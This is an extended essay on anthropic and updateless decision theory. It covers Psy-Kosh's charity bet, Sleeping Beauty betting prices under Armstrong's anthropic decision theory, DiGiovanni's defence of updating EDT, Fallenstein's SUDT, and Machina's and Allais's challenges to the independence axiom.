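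The drawback is small for an agent designed with a prior from the start. It is larger if the agent's concepts change as it learns, because its original prior may not describe the possibilities it now has to consider. As one remedy, Demski suggests that the agent keep its prior alongside its updated beliefs. The agent would still need to know which prior to keep, including which mathematical truths that prior should contain.

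## Several people or copies making one choice: the charity bet and Sleeping Beauty

All the problems so far need something that models the agent, whether a predictor, a driver reading a face or a shrewd card player. In 2009 Yudkowsky published a dilemma about copies that needs no such model, and the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh pointed out that it doesn't need copies either. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty ordinary people draw marbles from one of two buckets, chosen by a coin toss. The LessWrong post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates the problem more simply, with ten people and a charity.

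The ten people sit in separate rooms, and all of them want the charity to receive as much as possible. An organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of the ten at random to be a "decider". If it lands tails, he picks nine at random. He tells each person whether they are a decider, but not how many other deciders there are. Each decider then answers yes or no.

| Deciders' answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
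|---|---|---|
| All say yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say no | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

Suppose the ten can agree on a plan before the toss. If every decider says yes, the charity receives 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550 on average. If every decider says no, it receives $700 for certain, so they agree to say no.

Then one of them, Dana, learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was nine in ten after tails and one in ten after heads, so she now gives tails a probability of 90 per cent. If the other deciders reason as she does and give the same answer, saying yes is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, while saying no is still worth $700. Dana and every other decider therefore say yes, and the charity gets an average of $550 instead of $700.

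The post's challenge is to say which answer is right. Anyone who picks no must also find the mistake in the calculation that gives $910, and it isn't enough to reply that updateless decision theory requires that answer.

### Counting the deciders twice

Dana's 90 per cent is correct. If the ten played a thousand rounds, she would be a decider in about 500 of them, and the coin would have landed tails in about 450 of those. The $910 is also correct. It is the average amount the charity would receive per round in the rounds where Dana is a decider, if everybody always said yes.

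In the other 500 rounds, Dana is not a decider. The coin lands heads in 450 of them and tails in 50, so a policy of saying yes brings in an average of only 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190 per round. Compared with saying no, the policy gains an average of $210 per round when Dana is a decider and loses an average of $510 when she is not. Learning that she is a decider rules out the worlds where the policy loses on average. But in each of those worlds somebody else has been told that they are a decider and will reason the same way to the same answer.

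The proof that conditioning is harmless assumed that each possible world has only one observation. Here every world contains several people who observe different things, and at least one of them always learns that they are a decider. Learning this gives Dana strong evidence about which world is actual, but it gives the group none, because someone was bound to learn it.

The mistake can also be described as double counting. After tails, nine people each credit themselves with the whole $1,000. The deciders' claims add up to an average of 0.5 × 9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $4,550 for yes and 0.5 × 9 × $700 + 0.5 × $700 = $3,500 for no. Dividing by five, the average number of deciders, gives Dana's figures of $910 and $700. Her calculation counts the nine deciders twice, first by raising the probability of tails from 50 to 90 per cent and then by crediting each of them with the whole joint result.

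A commenter under the post corrects for this by imagining that the organiser splits the money equally among the deciders, who pass it on to the charity. Dana's share is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 if they all say yes, and 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140 if they all say no. These are the original $550 and $700 divided by five, so she can believe that tails is 90 per cent likely and still say no.

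Dividing the credit would be wrong in some cases, so it isn't just a device for getting the desired answer. Another commenter gives each decider a rock and lets an outsider choose for the whole group after opening one door. If the outsider picks the door at random and sees a rock, yes is worth $910 and there is no credit to divide. Saying yes after seeing a rock and no otherwise would bring in $805 on average, which beats the group's plan. But if a host who knows where the rocks are always opens a door with one behind it, the outsider learns nothing from seeing it, and yes is worth $550 again. An organiser who questions only deciders is like this host.

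In any round, nine of the ten people guess the coin correctly from what they have been told and one is misled. After tails, the misled person isn't a decider, so the error does no harm, but after heads, the misled person is the only decider. Each person is therefore right 90 per cent of the time, while the deciders, who control the money, are right in only half the rounds.

A CDT agent in Dana's position need not abandon the plan. If she expects the others to say no, saying yes is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10, because after tails her answer would cause a disagreement, while saying no is worth $700. If she expects the others to say yes, saying yes is worth $910 and saying no is worth $70. Each pattern is stable once people expect it, and causal reasoning alone doesn't pick the better one. The reversal comes from combining an updated probability with the assumption that the whole group will answer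 as she does.

A defender of updating could still insist that Dana cares about what the charity receives in the actual world, where she is a decider. This is the refuser's position in counterfactual mugging, but it is harder to defend here because the heads worlds Dana has excluded differ from the one she still considers possible only in who the decider is, and none of the ten people cares about that.

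The shared goal matters a great deal. Another comment shows this with a version of the mugging involving two strangers who care nothing for each other. A coin toss selects one of them to be asked for $100, and the other receives $10,000 if the selected person would pay. Before the toss, both would welcome an agreement to pay. Afterwards, the selected person knows that paying means a real person gets the $10,000, but doesn't care whether that person gets it.

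The post *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* treats Psy-Kosh's case and Yudkowsky's dilemma as puzzles about ordinary probability. Many people had blamed the paradox on *anthropic* reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists, or from one's place among those who do. Psy-Kosh's version makes that view hard to maintain, because everyone in it exists however the coin lands.

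### Sleeping Beauty

In the best-known anthropic puzzle, which Adam Elga discussed in 2000, the same person decides on different days. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day. If the coin landed heads, they put her back to sleep and never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

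"Halfers" answer one half, reasoning that Beauty knew on Sunday she would wake up, so she learns nothing about the coin when she does. Their answer follows from the *self-sampling assumption*, under which an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each world and then treats herself as a random pick from some *reference class* of observers in that world. Here the reference class contains Beauty's awakenings, so she gives 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday.

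"Thirders" answer one third. Under the *self-indication assumption*, an observer treats herself as randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist, given what she knows. She is then equally likely to be waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails or on Tuesday after tails.

Both views have awkward consequences. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, a thirder gives heads a probability of one half, which seems right for a fair coin, but a halfer gives it two thirds. Long-run frequencies don't decide between the views. A thousand runs will produce about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so heads is true in about half of the runs and at about a third of the awakenings.

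Armstrong proposes to work out what Beauty should do without first settling what she should believe. He points out that an EDT agent using self-sampling will generally act the same way as a CDT agent using self-indication, so we can't tell from her actions which assumption she holds. He relies only on what both sides accept: the ordinary probability of the coin, Beauty's utility function, the fact that her copies are identical, and standard decision theory for everything else.

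### What a bet on tails is worth

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She must decide the most she would pay, £x. Since she can't tell her awakenings apart, she will do the same on each. If she buys at that price, she loses £x once after heads and gains £(1 − x) twice after tails.

If she wants the total of all the gains to be as large as possible, then on Sunday buying has an expected value of

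½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive when x is below 2/3, so she should pay up to about 67 pence. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, the two gains after tails count as one, and the value is

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x.

She should then pay no more than 50 pence. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but both assign a probability of one half to heads. Armstrong concludes that the prices differ because the two Beauties have different values, not different beliefs.

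An average utilitarian's decision also depends on how many people she counts. If Beauty includes n people outside the experiment, the highest price she will pay becomes 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 50 pence when n is 0, about 57 pence when n is 1, and about 66 pence when n is 100. This resembles a familiar complaint about the self-sampling assumption, that its probabilities depend on the choice of reference class.

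Selfish copies' bets are harder to work out, as Armstrong shows using a variant with no Sunday. A machine creates one person after heads and two identical people, in separate rooms, after tails. The two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and after heads the machine is equally likely to create either. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about the body she has. She loses the price x with probability 1/4 (heads, and the machine created her), gains 1 − x with probability 1/2 (tails), and otherwise gets nothing. Her expected gain is ½ − 3x/4, so she pays up to 67 pence. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty counts whoever exists after heads as herself, since that person has exactly her thoughts. She therefore loses x with probability 1/2, and pays up to 50 pence.

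Armstrong needs up to three principles to get from these sums to what Beauty should do on waking. *Anthropic diachronic consistency* is the principle that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her later self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different. It lets Beauty use her Sunday calculation on Monday and Tuesday. For people the machine creates, who did not exist on Sunday, he adds *irrelevant outside details*, the principle that if two problems have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, how the agents came to be there makes no difference. These people should therefore act as if somebody had planned for them.

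Selfish copies want different things, so neither principle covers them. For these he uses *irrelevant inside details*, which requires the same decision in any two situations that allow the same linked decisions with the same utilities. By this principle, the psychologically selfish Beauty can use the same price as the average utilitarian.

A causal decision theorist could object that the principle for selfish copies already assumes that an agent should take linked choices into account. Armstrong answers that all selfish agents would benefit if everybody followed the principle, so they would want it to be universal. That gives an agent a reason to want others to comply, but not a reason to comply herself. The argument also depends on the consistency principle more than it seems to. Few people deny that Beauty can bind herself on Sunday. But 67 pence is the right price on Monday only if she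 should act as though she had bound herself even when she hasn't, and people who refuse to pay Omega reject that kind of reasoning.

### Linking people who are not identical

Identical copies know they will choose alike. To deal with agents who differ, Armstrong defines a *self-confirming linking* as a restriction on two agents' joint decisions that comes true if both of them believe it. Suppose two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma believe they will make the same choice. Both then cooperate, which makes the belief true, so it is a self-confirming linking. If they instead believe they will make opposite choices, both defect, so that belief is false and is not a self-confirming linking.

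*Anthropic decision theory* is his proposal that an agent should accept a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. She then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds without conditioning on her own existence or on being awake. He calls it the anthropic version of UDT and FDT.

In his example, each of Beauty's copies has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the coupon's colour, so the copies may no longer be identical. A copy who likes the colour values the coupon at an extra 5 pence. If the price is below 67 pence, both copies will buy if they believe that their decisions match, and if it is above 72 pence, both will refuse, so they can accept a linking that covers those prices. Between 67 and 72 pence, a copy who likes the colour might buy on the assumption that their decisions match while the other refuses,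 which would make the assumption false. The linking therefore can't cover those prices, and without it neither copy buys.

Two agents may also have several self-confirming linkings available. CDT can be seen as accepting one of them, that the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent. When different linkings favour different agents, the agents need an agreed way to divide the gains, and Armstrong leaves that problem open. He therefore makes only the practical claim that following his theory allows certain gains, and doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory. The two assumptions break down when there are infinitely many observers, but an agent using his theory can still choose in that case if her utilities are bounded or she has finitely many options.

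### Betting at four to one

EDT and the self-indication assumption each have plenty of supporters, but an agent who combines them pays too much for the coupon. On waking, Beauty gives tails a probability of 2/3. As an EDT agent, she also treats buying now as proof that she buys on her other awakening, so she counts two coupons after tails. Her calculation is

⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓ × x = 4/3 − 5x/3,

which is positive up to x = 4/5. She will pay as much as 80 pence, which amounts to betting on tails at odds of 4 to 1. One factor of two comes from believing that tails is twice as likely, and the other from counting twice as many purchases. At 80 pence, the expected result by the prior is ½ × 2 × 20p − ½ × 80p, a loss of 20 pence.

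These are the highest prices for a Beauty who wants the most money in total:

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50p | 67p |
| EDT | 67p | 80p |

The right price, calculated from the prior, is 67 pence. A CDT agent counts only the coupon in front of her, so she needs the updated probability to make up for the second purchase she leaves out. An EDT agent already counts both purchases, so if she also updates, she counts the second one twice. This is the same mistake Dana made, and she can avoid it by not updating on being awake.

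In 2010, the philosopher R. Briggs published a pair of bets that turn the overpayment into a certain loss. With small amounts filled in, the first bet, offered on Sunday, wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails, so it is worth 15 cents. The second, which a bookmaker offers at every awakening, loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. For an EDT agent using self-indication, it is worth ⅔ × 2 × $5.10 − ⅓ × $19.90, or about 17 cents. If she accepts every bet, she loses $4.70 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and many take vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality.

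### Updating all the same

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that an EDT agent can keep updating. Beauty's choice then depends on whether she can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she has nothing to update on yet, sees that the bets together lose money, and binds herself to take only the first. If she can't, then when she wakes she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, so she should take the second bet whether or not she took the first.

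Foresight alone wouldn't prevent her loss. On Sunday she can predict that she will accept the later bets, which lose $4.85 on average by Sunday's odds, but she would still take Sunday's bet because it gains her 15 cents on average. She would pay up to $4.85 for a way to commit herself to refusing the later bets.

Beauty loses $4.70 however the coin landed, whereas someone who refuses Omega's request gives up money only in a world that isn't actual. Her choice looks worse at first, but by the time she wakes she can't undo the Sunday bet. Accepting the second bet turns a gain of $15.20 into a loss of $4.70 after heads, and reduces a loss of $14.90 to $4.70 after tails. Refusing is better after heads but worse after tails, so she has to weigh one world against the other. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to use the probabilities she held on Sunday now that her beliefs have changed. He concedes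 that he can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that decisions should be best by the prior, but he objects that the Dutch book was meant to prove something to people who don't already hold that principle.

DiGiovanni also argues against testing a belief by whether it leads to good bets. A CDT agent can use the self-indication assumption and pay the correct 67 pence, while an EDT agent who uses it overpays. He finds it bizarre to use betting as the test for a belief about a coin, because a person would have to decide which decision theory is correct before deciding how likely tails is. Someone torn between CDT and EDT would have to update halfway. A person's probability would also have to vary with how much she cared about her copies.

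This seems a good objection to treating 67 pence as evidence about the probability of tails. It is a weaker reply to someone who accepts Beauty's probability of two thirds for tails but tells her, as one might tell Dana, not to use that figure in a calculation that already counts both purchases.

His positive case for updating starts from the probability that *I* would make a given observation in a given world. He calculates this by multiplying the chance that I exist in that world by the share of its observers who make the observation. If I was guaranteed to exist wherever conditions allowed it, the result is a form of the self-sampling assumption with a wide reference class. If I was more likely to exist the more observers there were, the result is the self-indication assumption. He considers both reasonable, and has some sympathy for those who reject the argument's first step on the grounds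 that nobody could have been a different observer.

DiGiovanni then uses the betting test against his opponents. Ten people close their eyes, and God picks one of them at random and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, God gives only that person a red jacket, and if it lands tails, he gives one to all ten. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that pays, say, $6 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Suppose you find yourself in a red jacket and care only about your own money.

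If you don't update on the jacket, you still give heads a probability of 1/2, so the bet seems to be worth $2.50 and you take it. But before the toss, you had a 1/20 chance of winning $6 and a 1/2 chance of losing $1, so a policy of accepting was worth minus 20 cents. Someone who updates gives heads a probability of 1/11, values the bet at minus 36 cents, and declines. So refusing to update doesn't guarantee that you do well by the prior. It works for an EDT agent only when everyone with the same evidence will make the same choice and the agent cares about all of their winnings.

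The jacket example counts against an agent who keeps her old probabilities and uses them to evaluate single acts, but not against one who chooses a whole policy by the prior, since she gets the minus 20 cents and declines the bet.

In the comments on the post, a critic argues that agents able to rewrite themselves will eventually stop updating, so nearly all the agents that ever exist will be non-updaters, and that it would be strange if the correct way to reason were one that almost nobody used. DiGiovanni replies that those agents will have had predecessors who bound them, and he has not. He agrees that an agent should bind itself when it gets the chance, starting from its beliefs at that moment. The critic asks why it should start there, since if it had known about the matter at fifteen, it would have bound itself to the beliefs it had then, and it could still choose to act as though it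 had. DiGiovanni answers that this would correct a mistake only from the standpoint of the person he used to be.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

With larger numbers of observers, the same calculation leads to Nick Bostrom's famous objection to the self-indication assumption. In his thought experiment, physicists have established that the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and nothing in physics favours one over the other. They are preparing an experiment to find out when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. He argues that he exists, and that existing is far more likely in the larger universe, so he will bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one. He would keep making that bet even if there were strong experimental evidence against him.

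Armstrong first points out that the number of philosophers must also differ between the two universes. If each universe had exactly one such philosopher, he would be a trillion trillion times more likely to exist in the larger one, but a trillion trillion times less likely to be the philosopher there, and the two factors would cancel. So suppose the smaller universe has one philosopher and the larger has a trillion trillion, all of whom make the same choice. The worlds then differ in how many linked deciders they contain, as they did in the charity bet, which had either one decider or nine.

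Using anthropic decision theory, the philosopher gives each universe a probability of one half. If he wants to maximize total wellbeing, he accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers will win the bet along with him, while in the smaller one a single philosopher will lose. Armstrong finds this no more peculiar than any other gamble in which an enormous benefit outweighs a small chance of getting it. If the philosopher is selfish, he doesn't care about the other winners and bets at even odds.

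An EDT agent who also used the self-indication assumption would count the philosophers twice, as Beauty did, and so would accept odds of a trillion trillion squared to one.

A selfish philosopher bets at even odds only if he regards whoever exists in the smaller universe as himself. If he cares only about the body he has, then by Armstrong's treatment of Snow White he would reason that this body is a trillion trillion times less likely to exist in the smaller universe, and he would bet like the altruist. Armstrong suggests elsewhere in the paper that selfishness isn't a stable idea, because an agent able to change its definition of selfishness would have a motive to do so.

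If some of the philosophers are selfish and others altruistic, an altruist can't count the selfish ones' winnings as results of their own choice. The two groups would choose differently even if everyone believed that all their choices matched, so no self-confirming belief links their choices.

This explains the bet without requiring the philosopher to be nearly certain of anything. But the physicists wanted to know how large the universe is, not to offer a bet, and the philosopher seemed presumptuous for claiming to know this without an experiment. Anthropic decision theory leaves them with the probability of one half that physics already gave them. Those who share DiGiovanni's view that beliefs need their own justification will think the original problem remains.

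Armstrong treats the *Doomsday argument* in a similar way. On the self-sampling assumption, we are more likely to be among the first hundred billion or so humans if there will never be many more, so extinction is probably closer than ordinary evidence suggests. He asks which of two coupons an average utilitarian would choose, one that pays £1 if humanity survives some danger or one that pays £1 if an unrelated event of the same probability happens.

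Suppose both probabilities are one half, and survival would make the total population ten times larger. Count £1 averaged over the smaller population as one unit of value. The first coupon is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, because it pays only when the population is larger. The second is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.275. The average utilitarian prefers the second coupon because she values a pound less when there are more people. She gives survival the same probability as everybody else, though her choice makes her look as if she expects doom. A total utilitarian would be indifferent between the coupons.

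### A reasoner who may never have existed

Fallenstein's post *SUDT* (2014) brings Psy-Kosh's case closer to counterfactual mugging. The title stands for "simple updateless decision theory", a simplified model for problems of this kind. Each problem in the model has a list of possible worlds and their probabilities, the situations in which somebody may have to choose, the options, and the utility of each policy's outcome in each world. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior probabilities. A commenter points out that the model assumes every coin toss comes before every choice.

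Omega gathers a million people who all reason in this way and puts them in separate rooms. It tosses a coin that has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose between H and T. If it lands tails, Omega asks only one of them, picked at random. Omega creates a benevolent AI if the coin lands heads and everybody chooses H, or if it lands tails and the one person asked chooses T. Otherwise it destroys the world.

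Under the prior, a policy of choosing T saves the world 99.9 per cent of the time. But once Omega asks you, the odds become about a thousand to one in favour of heads, because although tails was 999 times more likely than heads, you had only one chance in a million of being asked after tails. If you expect the others to choose as you do, H then seems almost certain to save the world. Everyone who reasons like this chooses H, and the world ends 99.9 per cent of the time. Dividing the credit also solves the problem here. After heads you are one of a million people responsible, and dividing by a million brings the odds back to 999 to one for tails.

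Fallenstein calls this the "probably counterfactual mugging". In Nesov's version, choosing by the prior benefits a world that the agent's observations have ruled out. Here it benefits a large set of worlds, and the observations have ruled out all but one in a million of them. The argument for T is that what happens in the excluded worlds still depends on your choice, because in most of them the coin landed tails and Omega asked somebody else who is reasoning exactly as you are.

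To explain why being asked doesn't let you dismiss those worlds, Fallenstein uses the idea of an *l-zombie*, a reasoner that exists only as an unrealised possibility. We can treat your deliberation after hearing Omega's question as a computation. In a world where Omega asks somebody else, nothing runs that computation, but it still has a definite result. When you reason about your own position, you should allow that you might be a computation that nothing runs. Even then, your result would match that of the person Omega did ask, so you can't treat that person's world as irrelevant.

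Concluding from your experiences that you are not an l-zombie doesn't help you tell whether anything runs your computation, because the computation would produce the same conclusion in worlds where nothing runs it. If every mathematically possible experience really occurs, there are no l-zombies, but Fallenstein argues that the reasoner in the supposedly excluded world is then as real as you are, which makes the case for considering that world stronger.

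This goes well beyond the suggestion that an agent might be a predictor's simulation, because nobody has ever run an l-zombie, even in a simulation. A person who thinks her own existence is the one thing she can be sure of won't agree to set it aside, and she has little reason to unless she already thinks she is choosing for the computation and not only for herself.

Fallenstein drew a more modest conclusion about belief from Yudkowsky's original dilemma. In Fallenstein's version, Omega makes a million copies of one person. It puts all of them in green rooms if the coin lands heads, or one in a green room and the rest in red rooms if it lands tails. Omega then asks whoever is in a green room to choose. The numbers are the same as before. A copy who wakes in a green room may well be right to think the coin landed heads, if she is merely curious. Fallenstein claims that she shouldn't use her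 probability of heads to calculate what to choose.

A commenter objects that the model can't represent self-interest, because its only outcomes are a saved world and a destroyed one. If the person Omega is speaking to cares whether she lives to enjoy the benevolent AI, and doesn't care what happens in worlds where she isn't present, she chooses H using the prior, without conditioning on anything. Another commenter uses copying to show why updateless theories have trouble with selfishness, a problem that also came up with the bomb. Two copies of an updateless agent will care equally about the first copy, while each copy of a selfish human will care more about itself.

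Fallenstein replies that an agent's values are part of the problem, and that a decision theory shouldn't dictate them. Someone with those selfish values should indeed choose H. But one can imitate conditioning by changing the utility function, which Fallenstein accepts as a real gap in the argument. The dispute about updating then becomes a dispute about what to care about, because if an agent gives the same utility to every outcome in worlds it doesn't experience, those worlds stop affecting its choice, just as if it had set their probabilities to zero.

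Fallenstein gives two reasons for not making that change. First, Fallenstein imagines being an l-zombie whose choice could still affect the real world, and would still care what happened there. Second, the imitation fails when a choice determines whether the agent exists. An agent that conditions on existing never has to assign a value to worlds without it, but an agent with the altered utility function has to give all those worlds some fixed value. If its choice can make them more or less likely, that value will affect what it does.

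## Caring about what might have been: Machina's indivisible treat

In every disputed case so far, what happened in an excluded world depended on the agent's choice or on what someone expected that choice to be. The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a case where an excluded outcome still seems to matter without any such link. A mother has a treat that she can't divide between her two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright.

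The coin lands heads, so one child, Ann, wins. The other, Ben, then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Ann the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she considers only what can still happen, he seems to be right, because she has the same options as before the toss. But she would have the same reason to toss again after every result, and nobody would ever get the treat.

Machina answers that the chance Ben has already had is still relevant. He risked losing and lost, and his mother can still take that past risk into account.

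Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain that a second toss would be unfair because, if only Ben gets another toss after losing, his overall chance is three quarters and Ann's is one quarter. They explain the preference for tossing by the idea that half a chance of something good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. Suppose the mother values giving a child a chance p of the treat at √p. Giving it to either child outright is then worth 1, and a single toss is worth 2 × √½, or about 1.41. Tossing again if Ben loses is worth √¾ + √¼, or about 1.37, so she should keep to the first result. If she tossed again every time he lost, Ben would be certain to get the treat eventually, which is worth the same as giving it to him at the start.

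The proof that conditioning is harmless doesn't cover this mother, because it assumes that a plan's value is the weighted average of its values in the separate worlds. She likes the world where Ann has the treat exactly as much as the one where Ben has it, so by that measure tossing a coin is no better than choosing. But she values how the chances are shared out, which can't be seen by looking at either world alone.

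### Looking only ahead

The economist Peter Hammond defends the opposing principle, that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Decision theorists often call this *consequentialism*, though it isn't the moral theory of that name. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Hammond 1988) counts anything that ought to affect a choice as part of its consequences, including regret and even how the agent reached the decision. "Ann has the treat after a fair toss" is then a different consequence from "Ann has the treat because her mother picked her". The mother can therefore follow the principle and still prefer honouring the toss to tossing again.

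The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) objects that if outcomes can include any amount of history, the rules of expected utility forbid no pattern of choices. This is a fair objection to the method in general, but it has less force here because fairness is the mother's own reason for tossing the coin, not an explanation invented to save the theory.

There may also be simpler reasons to refuse Ben. Bradley and Stefánsson mention the view that Ann acquires a claim to the treat when the coin lands, which gives her mother a present reason to let her have it. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* discusses several examples in which past risk seems to matter and explains each with other factors, such as an outside commitment or a choice point missing from the description. The mother may have promised to abide by the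 toss, and a second toss would teach Ben that complaining works. To test Machina's answer, we have to set these reasons aside and ask whether a chance of the treat is worth anything in itself.

Bradley and Stefánsson test this with a case in which being fair has a drawback. The mother could give the whole treat to a third child, or toss a coin between Ann and Ben, which would spoil a little of it. She tosses, and Ann wins. She could still give the third child the whole treat, which would do more good than giving Ann the slightly spoiled one. If she foresees that she will do this, tossing seems pointless. Bradley and Stefánsson find that conclusion too pessimistic, because people use coins to settle such matters all the time. They argue that the toss benefited both Ann and Ben, and that going back on it would destroy the benefit.

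On this account, Ben had a fair chance only if his mother would have given him the treat had he won, so the value of what she does after heads depends partly on what she would have done after tails. But the fair chance is something Ben had in the actual world. His mother needn't give any weight to the pleasure he would have had from the treat if the coin had landed the other way. Omega's $10,000, by contrast, goes to nobody in the world where the agent pays. Someone can therefore agree with Machina about the treat and still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

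### A million dollars for certain

People also have preferences about their own money that make it hard to keep to a plan while looking only ahead. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Bradley and Stefánsson present it as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
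| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A, the certain $1 million, over B. They also choose D over C, since a 10 per cent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

Together, these choices violate the *independence axiom*. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, states it in a form due to the economist Paul Samuelson. If one lottery is better than another, some chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second, provided that both otherwise lead to the same third lottery. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. So anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

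If u is utility and u($0) = 0, preferring A to B requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). Preferring D to C requires the opposite, so no utility function fits both choices. The mother also violates the axiom, as long as her outcomes record only who has the treat. She doesn't mind which child gets it, so the axiom implies that letting Ben have it in half the cases is no better than always giving it to Ann.

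According to Lotito, Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 what happens if the agent makes these choices in two stages. The agent first learns whether the ticket is numbered 12 to 100. If it is, which happens 89 per cent of the time, the agent has no choice to make and gets $1 million in the first game (A or B) or nothing in the second (C or D). Otherwise, in either game, it chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

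Before the draw, planning to take the million in the first game gives the same chances as A, and planning to gamble gives the same chances as B. In the second game, these plans give the same chances as C and D. An agent with the usual preferences therefore plans to take the million in the first game and to gamble in the second. But when it has to choose, it faces the same two options in both games. If it considers only what can still happen, it must choose the same way in both, so it abandons one of its plans.

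Suppose the agent prefers the certain million at that point. In the second game, a dealer can give it the plan of taking the million, then charge $1,000 to swap that for the plan of gambling, and the agent pays. If the ticket turns out to be one of the first eleven, the dealer charges another $1,000 to swap back, and the agent pays again. It ends up with the plan it had at the start and $2,000 less. If the ticket is one of the others, it has paid $1,000 and gained nothing. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*, and Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend every axiom of expected utility theory.

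Hammond proved that if an agent always carries out its plans and always chooses by what can still happen, whatever decision tree it faces, its preferences must satisfy independence. If its choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, it maximises expected utility.

### Changing the plan, keeping it, or never forming it

One response is to accept that preferences will change and plan for it. In the second game, an agent that does this foresees the second swap and declines the first. It keeps its $2,000 but gets only an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, though it would have preferred the gamble. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that such an agent can still be pumped in the usual sense, because it may pay for something it could have kept for free. For example, it might pay for a contract that holds it to the gamble, when it could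 have gambled without paying.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend a version of this response that leaves the agent with less to regret. Someone who chooses A to avoid risk or regret can avoid both in the second game too by taking the million. They think such an agent should plan from the start to take the million in both games, even though it would choose D over C if it had to decide before learning anything about the ticket. This means denying that a plan carried out in stages is worth the same as a single lottery with the same chances. They recommend keeping to the mother's toss because of a risk that has passed, but they don't recommend keeping to the gamble for that reason, since the earlier draw gave nobody a fair chance that the agent would take away by changing its mind.

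The second response is to keep to the plan. Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice* in a 1990 book. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and follows it, even when it would later prefer something else. It pays the dealer at most once and refuses to swap back.

Lotito illustrates the difference with Hammond's example of a person whose first choice is to take a drug while it is harmless and then stop, but who will want to continue once addicted. Someone who ignores the coming change of preference becomes an addict, while someone who foresees it never starts. A resolute person takes the drug and then stops, which would be the best result, but most people would doubt that it is possible. Declining a dealer's second offer is much easier than overcoming an addiction, so the example doesn't show that resolute agents are impossible in general.

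Thornley, drawing on Gustafsson, raises a different objection. When the time comes to gamble, either the resolute agent acts against its own preferences, which seems irrational, or it has changed them, in which case it no longer has the preferences that resolute choice was meant to defend. The post replies that an agent might care about its whole course of action and never have had a separate preference about this step. Machina's mother fits that description well. What she wants already takes the toss into account, so she isn't forcing herself when she gives Ann the treat afterward. But a person who would now rather have the million can't give the same reply.

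An agent that adopts expected utility never forms conflicting plans, because its preference between the million and the gamble doesn't depend on what happens with the other tickets. But it has to say either that the usual choices are a mistake or that the prizes differ in some way the table leaves out. Thornley argues that the prizes differ, because getting nothing after turning down a certain million is more disappointing than getting nothing when that was likely all along. Another commenter proposes a test in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns the result, so they can't be disappointed. One reader said they would still choose A and D, because the charity could do a lot with a million and they wouldn't want to risk its getting nothing. This is only one person's answer, but it suggests that disappointment may not fully explain the usual choices.

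### Whether updateless agents need independence

An updateless agent, like a resolute one, keeps Hammond's requirement about plans but drops his requirement about looking only ahead, so his proof doesn't apply to it. In a December 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Scott Garrabrant said that every argument he knew for maximising expected utility assumes that an agent stops caring about the worlds its observations rule out. He therefore called expected utility maximisation a mistake that the discovery of updateless reasoning should have exposed.

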